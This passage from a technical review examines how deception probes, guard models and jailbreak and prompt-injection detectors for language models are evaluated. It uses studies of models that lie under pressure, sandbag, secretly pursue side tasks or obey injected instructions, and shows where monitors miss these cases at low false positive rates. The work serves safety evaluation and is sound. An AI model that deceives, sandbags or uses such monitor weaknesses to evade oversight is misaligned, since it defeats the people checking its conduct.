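| MASK doubling down | 0.565 | 0.727 | 0.20 | 67% |

MASK is a benchmark that pressures models to lie. The gain on the first dataset looks mostly real, while much of the gain on the second may be luck.

The choice of datasets also affects the reported average gain of 0.108. Half of the ten datasets come from MASK, and "known facts" alone contributes 0.032 of the gain. Without it, the average would be 0.084. The paper also gives the gain as 20.5%, although 0.108 is 15.7% of 0.689. The larger figure is presumably the average of the percentage gains on each dataset, one of which is 86%.

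To get even the real part of this gain, a developer needs a way to pick the right prompt. Labelled examples of the relevant kind of deception would provide one, but the developer could also train a probe directly on those examples. When Natarajan and colleagues did this, the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

The researchers suggest choosing the prompt by threat model instead. For instance, a company worried about hidden capabilities would use a concealment prompt. They tested this on 16 synthetic datasets, one for each type of deception. The matching probe beat the default on 12 of them and ranked in the top three on eight, when chance would give three. This is decent evidence that matching helps, but it doesn't establish the paper's suggestion that choosing in advance can achieve 0.797, because the synthetic examples came from instructing a model to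 show each type of deception, which resembles how the probes were trained.

The matches on the real datasets also leave room for after-the-fact interpretation. A concealment prompt did best on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. That result seems natural, but a win for the "partial truth" prompt would have seemed equally natural, because a sandbagging model withholds part of what it knows. The test would be stronger if the expected match for each dataset were written down before any probes were scored.

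### What a "deceptive" label means

The default probe has an AUROC of 0.374 on MASK known facts, which is worse than chance. Reversing its scores would raise this to 0.626, closing most of the gap to the best prompt's 0.697. The probe therefore detects something related to deception on this dataset, but with the wrong sign.

In one of the paper's examples, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, told to protect the company, truthfully answers a question about the 737 MAX, and the default probe flags the answer. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe responds when a reply departs from what the role requires. In the training data, a reply that follows the instruction to be honest is both truthful and appropriate to the role, so the labels can't separate truthfulness from fit with the role.

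Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, isolates this problem in a simple game. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell the bit to an ally and the opposite to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies could be detecting either one.

For a rival, the two labels are always opposite. The same scores thus give two AUROCs that must add up to one:

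AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on conversations with rivals, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had hidden or erased the truth.

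The second probe had labelled rival data and about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement. The game also states the bit in the prompt, so the probe may just be reading a stored copy. Jayabahu did not test whether the same ambiguity caused the 0.374 on MASK. The experiment still shows that a score below chance does not prove the information is missing.

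In another experiment, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of its instructions and tested truth probes on rival conversations in two ways. Training a new probe for each version gave AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained on a fifteenth version and then left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. On one version, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986. Both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, so ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem. Papers should state whether they retrained the probe for each condition, because this choice, too, can determine the conclusion.

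### Prompt templates and unreadable verdicts

Guard models also need a prompt, and each developer has its own template that wraps the text to be checked in instructions to give a verdict. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested each of five guards with seven templates on the same 1,445 prompts. Six templates came from guard developers, and one was generic. The table gives accuracy in percent.

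| Guard model | Its own template | Worst of seven | Best of seven | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.8 | 85.8 | 86.8 | 1.0 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.1 | 81.1 | 82.3 | 1.2 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.2 | 59.1 | 62.4 | 3.3 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 60.4 | 54.3 | 61.1 | 6.8 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 63.2 | 48.6 | 69.3 | 20.7 |

The template hardly affects the scores of the two best guards. Young's main results and the runs with each guard's own template apparently used the same set-up but differ by up to 0.8 points, and the two best guards' scores vary across templates by about that much. But the template can determine whether ShieldGemma-2B ranks third or last. It scored worst with the generic template, so an evaluator who used that template for every guard to be fair would have put ShieldGemma at a disadvantage.

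None of the five guards did best with its own template. An evaluator who picked the best template for one guard and used the standard one for the others would repeat the unequal tuning described earlier, and readers couldn't tell from the results table.

The evaluator must also turn the guard's text into a verdict. Young's program looked for yes-or-no answers, tagged scores, safety labels and certain keywords, but it could not interpret 13–21% of Nemotron's outputs. How the evaluator scores such outputs can matter more than the template. Suppose a guard gives a correct verdict on 60% of prompts, a wrong one on 25% and no readable verdict on 15%. Its accuracy is 60% if unreadable outputs count as errors and about 71% if they are excluded.

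| Treatment of unreadable outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Count them as errors | 60.0% |
| Leave them out | 70.6% |
| Treat them as flags | 69.7% |

The last figure assumes that 65% of the prompts behind the unreadable outputs are harmful, the same proportion as in Young's test set. Any of the three rules might be reasonable. The last one, for example, fits a system that blocks a request whenever the guard fails to answer clearly. But a ten-point difference is larger than most gaps between competing guards, so an accuracy figure needs to come with the rule and the share of unreadable outputs.

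### When hundreds of test-set choices matter little

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) give an unusually full account of their choices. They disclose that they had scored about 944 configurations on their 2,700 test responses. Their probe is also logistic regression on activations, but it detects hallucinations, here meaning statements in a response that the supplied documents don't support, so it isn't a safety classifier in this report's sense.

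One of the choices they made on test data was how to combine the probe with an existing text-based detector. The combined score is

s = α · (detector score) + (1 − α) · (probe score)

Rathmayr and colleagues tried 21 values of α and kept 0.45. This raised the AUROC by 0.0004 over an equal blend, from 0.9236 to 0.9240. F1 rose more, from 0.804 to 0.820, because changing α moves the scores relative to a fixed threshold.

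They also measured the bias from choosing among 84 combinations of α and underlying language model. On each of 400 random splits, they picked the best combination on one half of the test set and scored it on the other. The score on the first half was too high by an average of 0.002 in AUROC and 0.007 in F1, which is negligible next to the blend's lead of 0.060 in AUROC over the detector alone.

The candidates were nearly equal and the test set was large, so chance could create only small differences between their scores. AUROC varied by at most 0.004 for any α between 0.30 and 0.50, whereas switching between Natarajan's instruction pairs could change it by 0.3 on a dataset of about 200 samples. Readers therefore can't judge the bias from the number of configurations unless they also know how much the scores differ. The split-half check covers only 84 of the 944 configurations, though in a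 separate comparison, another choice made on the test set, the number of dimensions kept before training, produced a gain of no more than 0.007.

Some choices that involved no search made a bigger difference. The 0.924 comes from pooling responses by six language models whose hallucination rates range from 9.3% to 55.8%, so some of the apparent skill comes from telling models with high rates from models with low ones. Averaging the six separate AUROCs gives 0.896, and the difference of 0.028 is 70 times the gain from choosing α. During development, the authors accidentally trained probes in one numerical format and ran them in another, which cut AUROC by between 0.02 and 0.16.

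### A multiverse analysis for a probe

A developer can show the effect of such choices by reporting the result under every reasonable combination of them. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) introduced this method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They reanalysed two studies that claimed a link between women's menstrual cycles and their religious and political attitudes. In the first study, they found five choices in preparing the data, each with two to five options, for a total of 180 combinations. They removed 60 inconsistent combinations and ran the original test on the remaining 120 datasets.

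The published analysis found a significant effect on religiosity, with p = 0.012, but only seven of the 120 datasets gave a significant result. In the second study, 88 of 210 did. One influential choice was whether to count women who described themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner" as single, count them as being in a relationship, or leave them out.

A developer has the same three options for a borderline category in a safety dataset. For example, a deception probe might be tested on replies that include some evasive ones, which avoid the question without saying anything false. The developer wants to know whether training with a concealment prompt produces a better probe than training with the default prompt. A small multiverse analysis takes four steps.

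1. List the choices and their reasonable options. Evasive replies could count as deceptive, count as honest or be dropped. The prompt could be the default or the concealment pair. The probe could average all the tokens of a reply or all but the last five.
2. Combine them, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 versions.
3. Remove contradictions. The concealment prompt treats evasion as deceptive, so it makes no sense to test that probe with evasive replies labelled honest. Ten versions remain.
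4. Train and score all ten, and report every result.

The AUROCs below are invented.

| Evasive replies | Default, all tokens | Default, without last five | Concealment, all tokens | Concealment, without last five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Honest | 0.83 | 0.84 | – | – |
| Dropped | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The choice of tokens changes the score by at most 0.02 and never affects which prompt scores higher, but how the developer treats evasive replies does. The concealment prompt is ahead by at least 0.10 if the developer counts these replies as deceptive but slightly behind if the developer drops them, so a paper could truthfully report either result.

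The right label depends on whether the classifier's users want it to catch evasion, so scores can't determine it. If they do, only the top row is relevant, and the concealment prompt performs best under both token rules. Steegen and colleagues recommend using better theory or measurement to narrow the options in this way. For instance, a clearer question about relationships would have cut their first multiverse from 120 datasets to 40.

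A multiverse shows how much a result varies across reasonable choices, whereas a declared grid search looks for the best setting. The highest of the ten scores, 0.84, has no special status, and reporting it alone would hide the variation. Someone must still judge which options are reasonable, and a developer could make a fragile finding look robust by adding options that barely change the result. Fixing the choices in advance prevents them from depending on the data, but Steegen and colleagues point out that it leaves them just as arbitrary.

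Training a guard model repeatedly takes a lot of compute, but a developer can still build a multiverse by varying the labels, the template and the treatment of unreadable outputs.

### AI analysts

AI agents can now carry out a whole data analysis, from cleaning the data to writing the report. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 such analyses with four language models on three datasets. One was a well-known dataset for testing whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. In an earlier study of that dataset, 20 of 29 human teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. The AI analysts disagreed in a similar way, even though those working on the same dataset all had the same hypothesis and had to estimate the same quantity.

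The instructions could change the agents' conclusions. Some agents were told that the hypothesis was implausible, and others were encouraged to search for analyses that supported it. The share of agents reporting support differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the two groups, depending on the dataset. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible had a modest effect. An AI auditor rejected 57% of the analyses from the most strongly encouraged agents, compared with 23% under neutral instructions. Removing the rejected analyses reduced the gap but did not close it.

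The same incentives apply to safety classifiers, although none of the three datasets concerned them. A developer who asks an agent to make a new probe beat the baseline may receive one result and never learn how many label rules or prompts the agent tried. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the agent's exact instructions along with the code and data. They also see an opportunity, because the same agents can run a large multiverse analysis that few human teams would have time for.

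A written account of the chosen analysis won't be enough to reconstruct these choices. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) used language models to extract the decisions from 204 of the AI analyses of the referee data and 19 by human teams. The written reports alone revealed about 64% of the decisions in the AI analyses and 53% in the human ones. For a safety classifier, the scoring code and a log of every run would let others find choices that the developer didn't think to mention.

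## The choice of metric and decision threshold

Even after the developer has settled the labels and prompts, one set of scores can yield very different accuracy figures, depending on which metric the developer chooses and, for most metrics, which threshold. AUROC needs no threshold, so it can be a poor guide to how a classifier performs at the one threshold it will use.

### How a high AUROC can hide poor detection

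Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate (FPR). Plotting recall against the FPR gives the ROC curve. The area under it, AUROC, equals the average recall over all FPRs from 0 to 100%. A system that can flag at most 1% of harmless requests uses only the first hundredth of that range.

Two invented classifiers show how much the choice of metric matters. With classifier A, 2% of harmless prompts score above every harmful prompt, and the rest score below every harmful prompt. With classifier B, 98% of harmful prompts score above every harmless prompt, and the other 2% score below every harmless prompt. Both classifiers have an AUROC of 0.98, but at a false positive rate of 1%, A catches no harmful prompts and B catches 98% of them.

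In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and used a language model to judge whether each agent misled the user about what it had done. They then replayed the transcripts through an open model and trained probes on its activations. The probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 runs with such a claim and 295 without.

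| FPR per harmless turn | Runs with a false claim that the probe caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) |

The FPR here is measured per turn, while recall is measured per run, and runs in this benchmark average 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, an FPR of 1% per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about 15% of harmless 16-turn runs (1 − 0.99¹⁶). The share would be smaller if the false alarms clustered in a few runs. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that with n turns per run and an FPR of p per turn, between p and np of harmless runs set off an alarm.

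AUROC provides a rough benchmark for judging how bad these recall figures are. If the scores of harmful and harmless examples formed two bell curves of equal width, AUROC alone would determine the recall at every FPR. The table compares this predicted recall with the measured recall for five monitors, in order: the AgentDecept probe, three monitors from Gao, and a linear classifier that detects harmful intent, from *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026).

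| What the monitor detects | AUROC | Target FPR | Recall predicted from AUROC | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims by agents | 0.979 | 1% | 71% | 19% |
| High-stakes requests | 0.957 | 5% | 78% | 64% |
| Upcoming refusals | 0.935 | 5% | 69% | 72% |
| Agents obeying injected instructions | 0.922 | 5% | 64% | 0% |
| Harmful intent | 0.975 | 1% | 67% | 71% |

The prediction is close in two rows and far off in the other two. It is least reliable for the agent monitors, partly because their AUROC and false alarms are measured over different units. The 0% in the fourth row means that the monitor caught none of 38 cases. This sample is slightly smaller than the 40 cases Gao had set in advance as the minimum for a conclusive test.

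A small difference in AUROC can also accompany a large difference in detection at a low FPR. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect agents that secretly pursue a second task. On one benchmark, their strongest probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read the agent's actions as text. But at an FPR of 1%, one of their probes flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a text monitor built on the language model Kimi K3.

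An overall AUROC may also hide a complete failure on one family of attacks. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examines jailbreak detectors that depend on a random sample of reference prompts. For the language model Mistral, recall on one family of attacks ranged from 0 to 100% at the 5% threshold depending on the sample, while the overall AUROC stayed fairly stable. The detectors' preset seeds ranked first of 50 by AUROC on three language models and second on a fourth, which is unlikely to be chance.

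Reporting recall at a low FPR avoids much of this problem. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) traces the practice to privacy research, where attacks that looked strong on average accuracy identified nobody at realistic thresholds. But recall at a single FPR is noisy, so *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) measures the area under the ROC curve between FPRs of 0.1% and 10% on a logarithmic scale, which gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%.

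### Rare harm and low precision

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier has a recall of 90% and an FPR of 1%. A million requests then include 100 harmful ones, of which the classifier flags 90. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, or 9,999. Precision is 90 / 10,089, or about 0.9%, so more than 99% of the flags are false alarms.

In general, if π is the share of requests that are harmful,

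precision = π · recall / (π · recall + (1 − π) · FPR)

| Share of harmful requests | FPR | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1% | 98.9% | 0.94 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.9% | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 8.3% | 0.15 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 47.4% | 0.62 |

Recall is 90% in every row. The first two rows show the same classifier, with the same AUROC, on a balanced test set and then on realistic traffic. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which studies probes for mistakes in an agent's use of tools, treats AUROC's independence from class balance as an advantage when error rates differ between models. That independence also means that AUROC does not reflect the fall in precision between the first two rows.

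Whether 0.9% precision is acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged request. It may be good enough for a low-compute first stage that sends 1% of traffic to a better classifier, but users would be very annoyed if the system refused every flagged request.

### How many harmless examples a low FPR needs

Many safety test sets are too small to measure the FPRs in that table. If a classifier flags 2 of 200 harmless prompts, the measured FPR is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. In a million harmless requests, that range is roughly 1,000 to 36,000 false alarms. Bajwa and Poesio do not report recall at 1% FPR for test sets with fewer than 100 harmless examples, because a single false alarm would put the FPR above 1%.

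Setting a threshold that keeps the false positive rate (FPR) low also requires many harmless examples. The most cautious choice based on m harmless examples is the highest score among them. Its true FPR exceeds a limit α only if all m examples miss the top-scoring fraction α of harmless traffic, which has probability (1 − α)^m. To keep that probability at or below 5%, m must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α).

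| Highest acceptable FPR | Harmless examples needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers are minimums, and the resulting threshold may be so high that the classifier catches very little. The examples must also be independent, so ten attempts at one task don't count as ten examples. Gao applied this rule to a benchmark of web agents with only 23 independent harmless cases. The monitor's AUROC was 0.874, but no threshold could meet even the 10% limit with enough confidence, so Gao didn't set one.

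### Thresholds tuned on test data

A test set of n examples has up to n + 1 thresholds that give different predictions. If the developer uses the test labels to pick the best one, the result contains selection bias. In the first section's invented test set of ten prompts, F1 was 0.67 at a threshold of 0.5 and would be 0.80 at 0.25.

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) ranks its small jailbreak detector and seven other models by the highest F1 each achieved on the 200 test prompts, half of them harmful, across all the thresholds tried. The table shows five of the eight models.

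| Model | Highest F1 | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.828 | 0.839 | 87% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.807 | 0.864 | 91% | 8% |
| GuardNet | 0.714 | 0.747 | 85% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.428 | 0.802 | 28% | 3% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.000 | 0.600 | 0% | 1% |

Flagging all 200 prompts would give an F1 of 0.667. GuardNet's 0.714 is only slightly better, and at the threshold that gives this score, it flags more than half of the harmless prompts. Qwen2.5-7B and ProtectAI v2 score below 0.667, which a complete search would rule out, so their searches must have left out the lowest thresholds. Qwen2.5-7B ranks below GuardNet on F1 but has a higher AUROC. The order of the top two is also doubtful, because the recall and FPR listed for Llama-3.1-8B imply an F1 of 0.915, which would put it first.

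GuardNet's score of 0.714 comes from a threshold of 0.80, although the finished system uses 0.65. On a separate set of 50 prompts, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 raised F1 from 0.77 to 0.92. Some of that gain may be real, since a classifier whose scores all run high needs a higher threshold. Scoring a fresh test set at 0.65 would show how much of the gain is real. Neves and colleagues themselves warn against tuning the threshold on the final test set.

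Hollinsworth and colleagues also used test data to set their thresholds, placing each one at the 99th percentile of the scores for harmless test steps. This makes the comparison fair because every detector has the same FPR of 1%. But an operator has to choose the threshold before seeing the traffic, so the actual FPR may not be 1%.

### Choosing a threshold by weighted errors

Kramár and colleagues used a simple rule, choosing each threshold to minimise the weighted error rate described earlier on validation data. Missed attacks have a weight of 5, false alarms on harmless security questions 2, and false alarms on ordinary traffic 50. The published test errors match the following formula:

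error = (5 · average miss rate + 2 · average FPR on security questions + 50 · average FPR on ordinary traffic) / 57

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, the three averages are 11.5%, 16.9% and 0.5%, which gives 2.04%. The validation data contained no harmless security questions, so only the weights 5 and 50 affected the choice of threshold. Under these weights, another percentage point of false alarms is worthwhile only if the classifier catches at least ten more percentage points of attacks.

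The weights apply to rates, and attacks are rare, so weighting the false-alarm rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate does not make one false alarm as bad as ten missed attacks. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, this weighting treats each missed attack as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

Kramár and colleagues initially gave missed attacks a weight of 1. They found the resulting miss rates too high, raised the weight to 5, and published both sets of results. The table ranks four of the 15 classifiers that appear in both sets.

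| Classifier | Rank with weight 5 | Rank with weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 1st (2.04%) | 8th (1.32%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2nd (2.21%) | 4th (0.94%) |
| Attention probe with a sliding window, 20 heads | 6th (2.74%) | 1st (0.87%) |
| Plain attention probe | 8th (3.53%) | 3rd (0.94%) |

The prompted models output only yes or no and have no threshold to adjust, so their error rates are the same under both weightings. The probes got new, stricter thresholds when missed attacks counted for less. The plain attention probe then ranked third despite missing 92% of attacks in long prompts. Neither ranking is correct for everyone, and a company that weighs errors differently would need to recompute them with its own weights.

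### When a threshold sweep on test data is harmless

Kramár and colleagues also built cascades, in which a probe classifies the clear cases and Gemini classifies the uncertain ones. They swept thresholds on the test data to plot error against compute, and argue that this is not a problem because they swept only one parameter.

That is a reasonable defence for a large test set. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, recall measured on n attacks is within √(ln(40) / 2n) of the true recall at every threshold at once, with 95% confidence. For the 918 short attacks in the test set, this limit is 4.5 percentage points. A single threshold fixed in advance would have a margin of up to 3.2 points, so the freedom to choose the threshold adds little to the margin. With only 25 attacks, the limit would be 27 points, so the number of examples matters more than the number of parameters.

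The argument also works better for the whole curve than for its best point. Each point on an ordinary ROC curve is a fair estimate for one threshold, and the curve shows the trade-off between thresholds. But Kramár and colleagues highlight the cascade with the lowest error, and that minimum is biased downwards if it comes from the test data. Their general cascade has two thresholds, one on each side of the uncertain range, which can roughly double the limit above. The paper is unclear about which data they used, because in another passage they write that they chose the thresholds on the validation set.

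### Calibration and drifting scores

A score of 0.9 looks like a 90% probability of harm, but it often isn't. A classifier is calibrated if 90% of its verdicts with 90% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of miscalibration sorts N verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

expected calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) · |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

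where nₘ is the number of verdicts in bin m. Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured this error for nine guard models on 12 datasets. The best average was 14.4% for prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% for responses, from MD-Judge. Several guards gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence, which was more than their accuracy justified.

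A classifier can have a high F1 and still be poorly calibrated. On prompts containing jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%. Most of that error must come from underconfidence, meaning that on many of these prompts WildGuard was right more often than its confidence implied. An F1 of 92.8% implies that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the calibration error than the share of wrong verdicts.

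Liu and colleagues tested ways to correct the scores without retraining. Temperature scaling divides the raw score z by a constant T, fitted on validation data, before converting it to a probability:

p = σ(z / T)

Temperature scaling can fix overconfidence, but it keeps all the scores in the same order and on the same side of 0.5, so AUROC and the verdicts at that threshold stay the same. Contextual calibration gives the guard model an input with no content to estimate its bias towards one verdict, then subtracts that bias, which can change verdicts. Contextual calibration needs no validation set and worked well on prompts, but temperature scaling helped more on responses.

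Calibration also depends on how common harmful prompts are. If a classifier is calibrated on a balanced test set, a score of 0.9 means the odds are 9 to 1 that the prompt is harmful. If only one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, and the score distributions for harmful and harmless prompts stay the same, the odds fall to 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%.

Scores can also drift when the harmless traffic changes. In Gao's tests on agents facing injected instructions, two monitors with thresholds meant to give an FPR of 10% had FPRs of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data. When harm is very rare, the share of all traffic that the classifier flags almost equals its FPR, so an operator can detect this drift without labels, though a fall in recall is much harder to notice.

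### Comparison at a matched false positive rate

Any classifier catches more harm if it flags more prompts, so comparing two classifiers at their default thresholds can favor the one that flags more. Mishra and colleagues avoided this when they compared harm classifiers with the refusals of 15 language models. A model's refusals have no adjustable threshold, so for each model the researchers set every classifier's threshold to flag exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused. On the reworded prompts described earlier, the typical model refused 32.1% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones.

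| Classifier | Harmful prompts caught (median) |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, end of the request | 23% |
| Word counts | 23.9% |
| Linear probe, end of the request | 31.5% |
| The model's own refusals | 32.1% |
| Sentence embeddings, logistic regression | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 43.9% |

Latent Guard is a published method that compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. Using activations from the end of the request, it caught fewer harmful prompts than the model's own refusals did in 13 of the 15 models, and more in none. With activations from just before the reply, it caught more than the refusals did in 12 models, but there it mostly tracked whether the model would refuse. Every activation-based classifier had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on ordinary held-out prompts, so that test could not have revealed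 these differences.

The refusal figure is probably too low because Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a list. Of 135 audited replies to harmful prompts that this rule counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Part of Latent Guard's lead just before the reply therefore comes from refusals that the rule missed.

The matched thresholds are uncertain because they depend on about 24 flagged prompts out of 536 for a typical model. The choice of harmless prompts matters even more. The harmless set combined harmless requests in jailbreak-style wrappers with ordinary requests reworded to sound alarming, and the researchers repeated the comparison with each kind alone. The table shows the result for the linear probe at the end of the request.

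| Harmless prompts used to match the FPR | Probe's median lead over refusals, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Both kinds | −2.0 |
| Jailbreak-style only | −7.9 |
| Alarming wording only | +47.1 |

The 47-point lead was measured at a threshold matched on alarming prompts alone. At that threshold, the probe wrongly flagged 59% of the jailbreak-style harmless prompts, while the models refused about 4% of them.

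## Test examples from the same sources as the training data

A classifier's threshold or weights can suit one source of harmless prompts but be badly wrong for another. Most published tests would miss this problem because their test examples come from the same datasets as the training examples.

### How a classifier can score well by recognising the dataset

Benchmarks for malicious prompts usually combine many public datasets, and many of these contain only one class, such as a collection of jailbreaks (all harmful) or an archive of office emails (all harmless). Each dataset also has its own format, length and vocabulary. A classifier can therefore get most labels right by recognising where a prompt came from, without learning what makes it harmful.

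Fomin assembled a benchmark of this kind from 18 datasets, with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract a secret password, and ordinary material such as emails from the energy company Enron. Fomin merged two datasets that use the same password set-up, which left six malicious datasets, five harmless ones and six mixed ones.

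Suppose a classifier relied entirely on this shortcut, identifying each prompt's dataset perfectly and using the malicious share of that dataset as its score. Given the published dataset sizes and class shares, it would label about 90% of the prompts correctly at a threshold of 0.5 and have an AUROC of 0.974.

It is also easy to identify which dataset an example came from. Fomin trained a logistic regression to do this from the language model's activations. It was right 89.1% of the time with raw activations and 96.6% with sparse-autoencoder features, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

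A random split leaves the shortcut in place, because every dataset contributes to both the training and test sets. Averaging over seeds or splits doesn't help either. The score of one run is roughly

score = accuracy on new sources + benefit from shared sources + random error

Averaging k independent runs divides the standard deviation of the random error by √k but leaves unchanged the benefit of testing on the same sources as the training data. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, report an AUROC of 0.998 for a linear probe, with a standard deviation of only 0.0001 across five random folds. On datasets left out of training, the same kind of probe averaged 0.814.

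### Leave-one-dataset-out results

Leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) keeps the test examples from sharing sources with the training data. The developer trains a classifier on every dataset except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin adapted the method from research on image classification and compared it with ordinary five-fold cross-validation, using linear probes on four language models.

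| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, LODO | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The AUROCs in the last row imply a gap of 16.9 points rather than 16.5. For Llama-3.1-8B, the drop means the probe misranks 8.8% of harmful-harmless pairs instead of 0.4%, or 22 times as many. A larger model may not help, since the LODO AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B was 0.910.

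Official test sets don't solve the problem. Six of the datasets come with one, and the Llama-3.1-8B probe had an AUROC of 0.997 on those six test sets. The next table gives the probe's accuracy on each dataset with and without other examples from that dataset in its training data.

| Dataset | Official test set | LODO | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (half malicious) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
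| Mosscap (all malicious) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire (40% malicious) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (all harmless) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset (37% malicious) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard (30% malicious) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The gaps are approximate because the two columns use different samples of each dataset. The deepset test set has only 116 prompts, so its gap could easily be zero. The Enron gap is the most worrying for an operator because the false positive rate on office emails rises from 0.8% to 17.4%.

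Recognising the dataset can't explain the largest gap, on jayavibhav, because half of that dataset's prompts are malicious, so knowing a prompt's source doesn't help predict its label. The probe must have learned features that separate the two classes there but not elsewhere, perhaps because many of the attacks follow the same templates. Across five of the six mixed datasets, the average gap between cross-validation and LODO was 12.5 points. Fomin left out the sixth, BIPIA, because 95% of its prompts are malicious.

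Accuracy on a new dataset is also hard to predict. The Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. On InjecAgent, a dataset of malicious instructions hidden in the output of software tools, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks, while the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none.

### Coefficient retention

Fomin also tried to identify the features responsible, using sparse-autoencoder features because they are easier to interpret than raw activations. Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j in a classifier trained on all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset i is left out. The feature's coefficient retention is

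rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier, and 1.9, 1.8 and 0.2 when the developer leaves out each of three datasets in turn, its retention is 0.2 / 2.0 = 0.1. Most of the feature's weight comes from the third dataset. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5.

Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 on Gemma-3-27B. The Llama share of 28% would fall to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rise to 56% with 0.7. Eight of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active about as often on harmless prompts as on malicious ones, which might have revealed them as shortcuts. The other six were much more active on malicious prompts and looked like good evidence of an attack.

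However, low retention doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut. Nearly all the password attacks come from Mosscap, so a feature that correctly detects requests for a secret could lose most of its weight when Mosscap is left out. Six of the features that Fomin classed as shortcuts depended on that dataset.

Removing all 14 shortcuts from the Llama classifier changed its average AUROC on the mixed datasets by only 0.001, because other features replaced them. So Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Retention is more useful as a warning that a classifier's explanation for a verdict may depend on a quirk of one dataset.

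### Remedies that did not close the gap

Fomin tested seven remedies, six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B.

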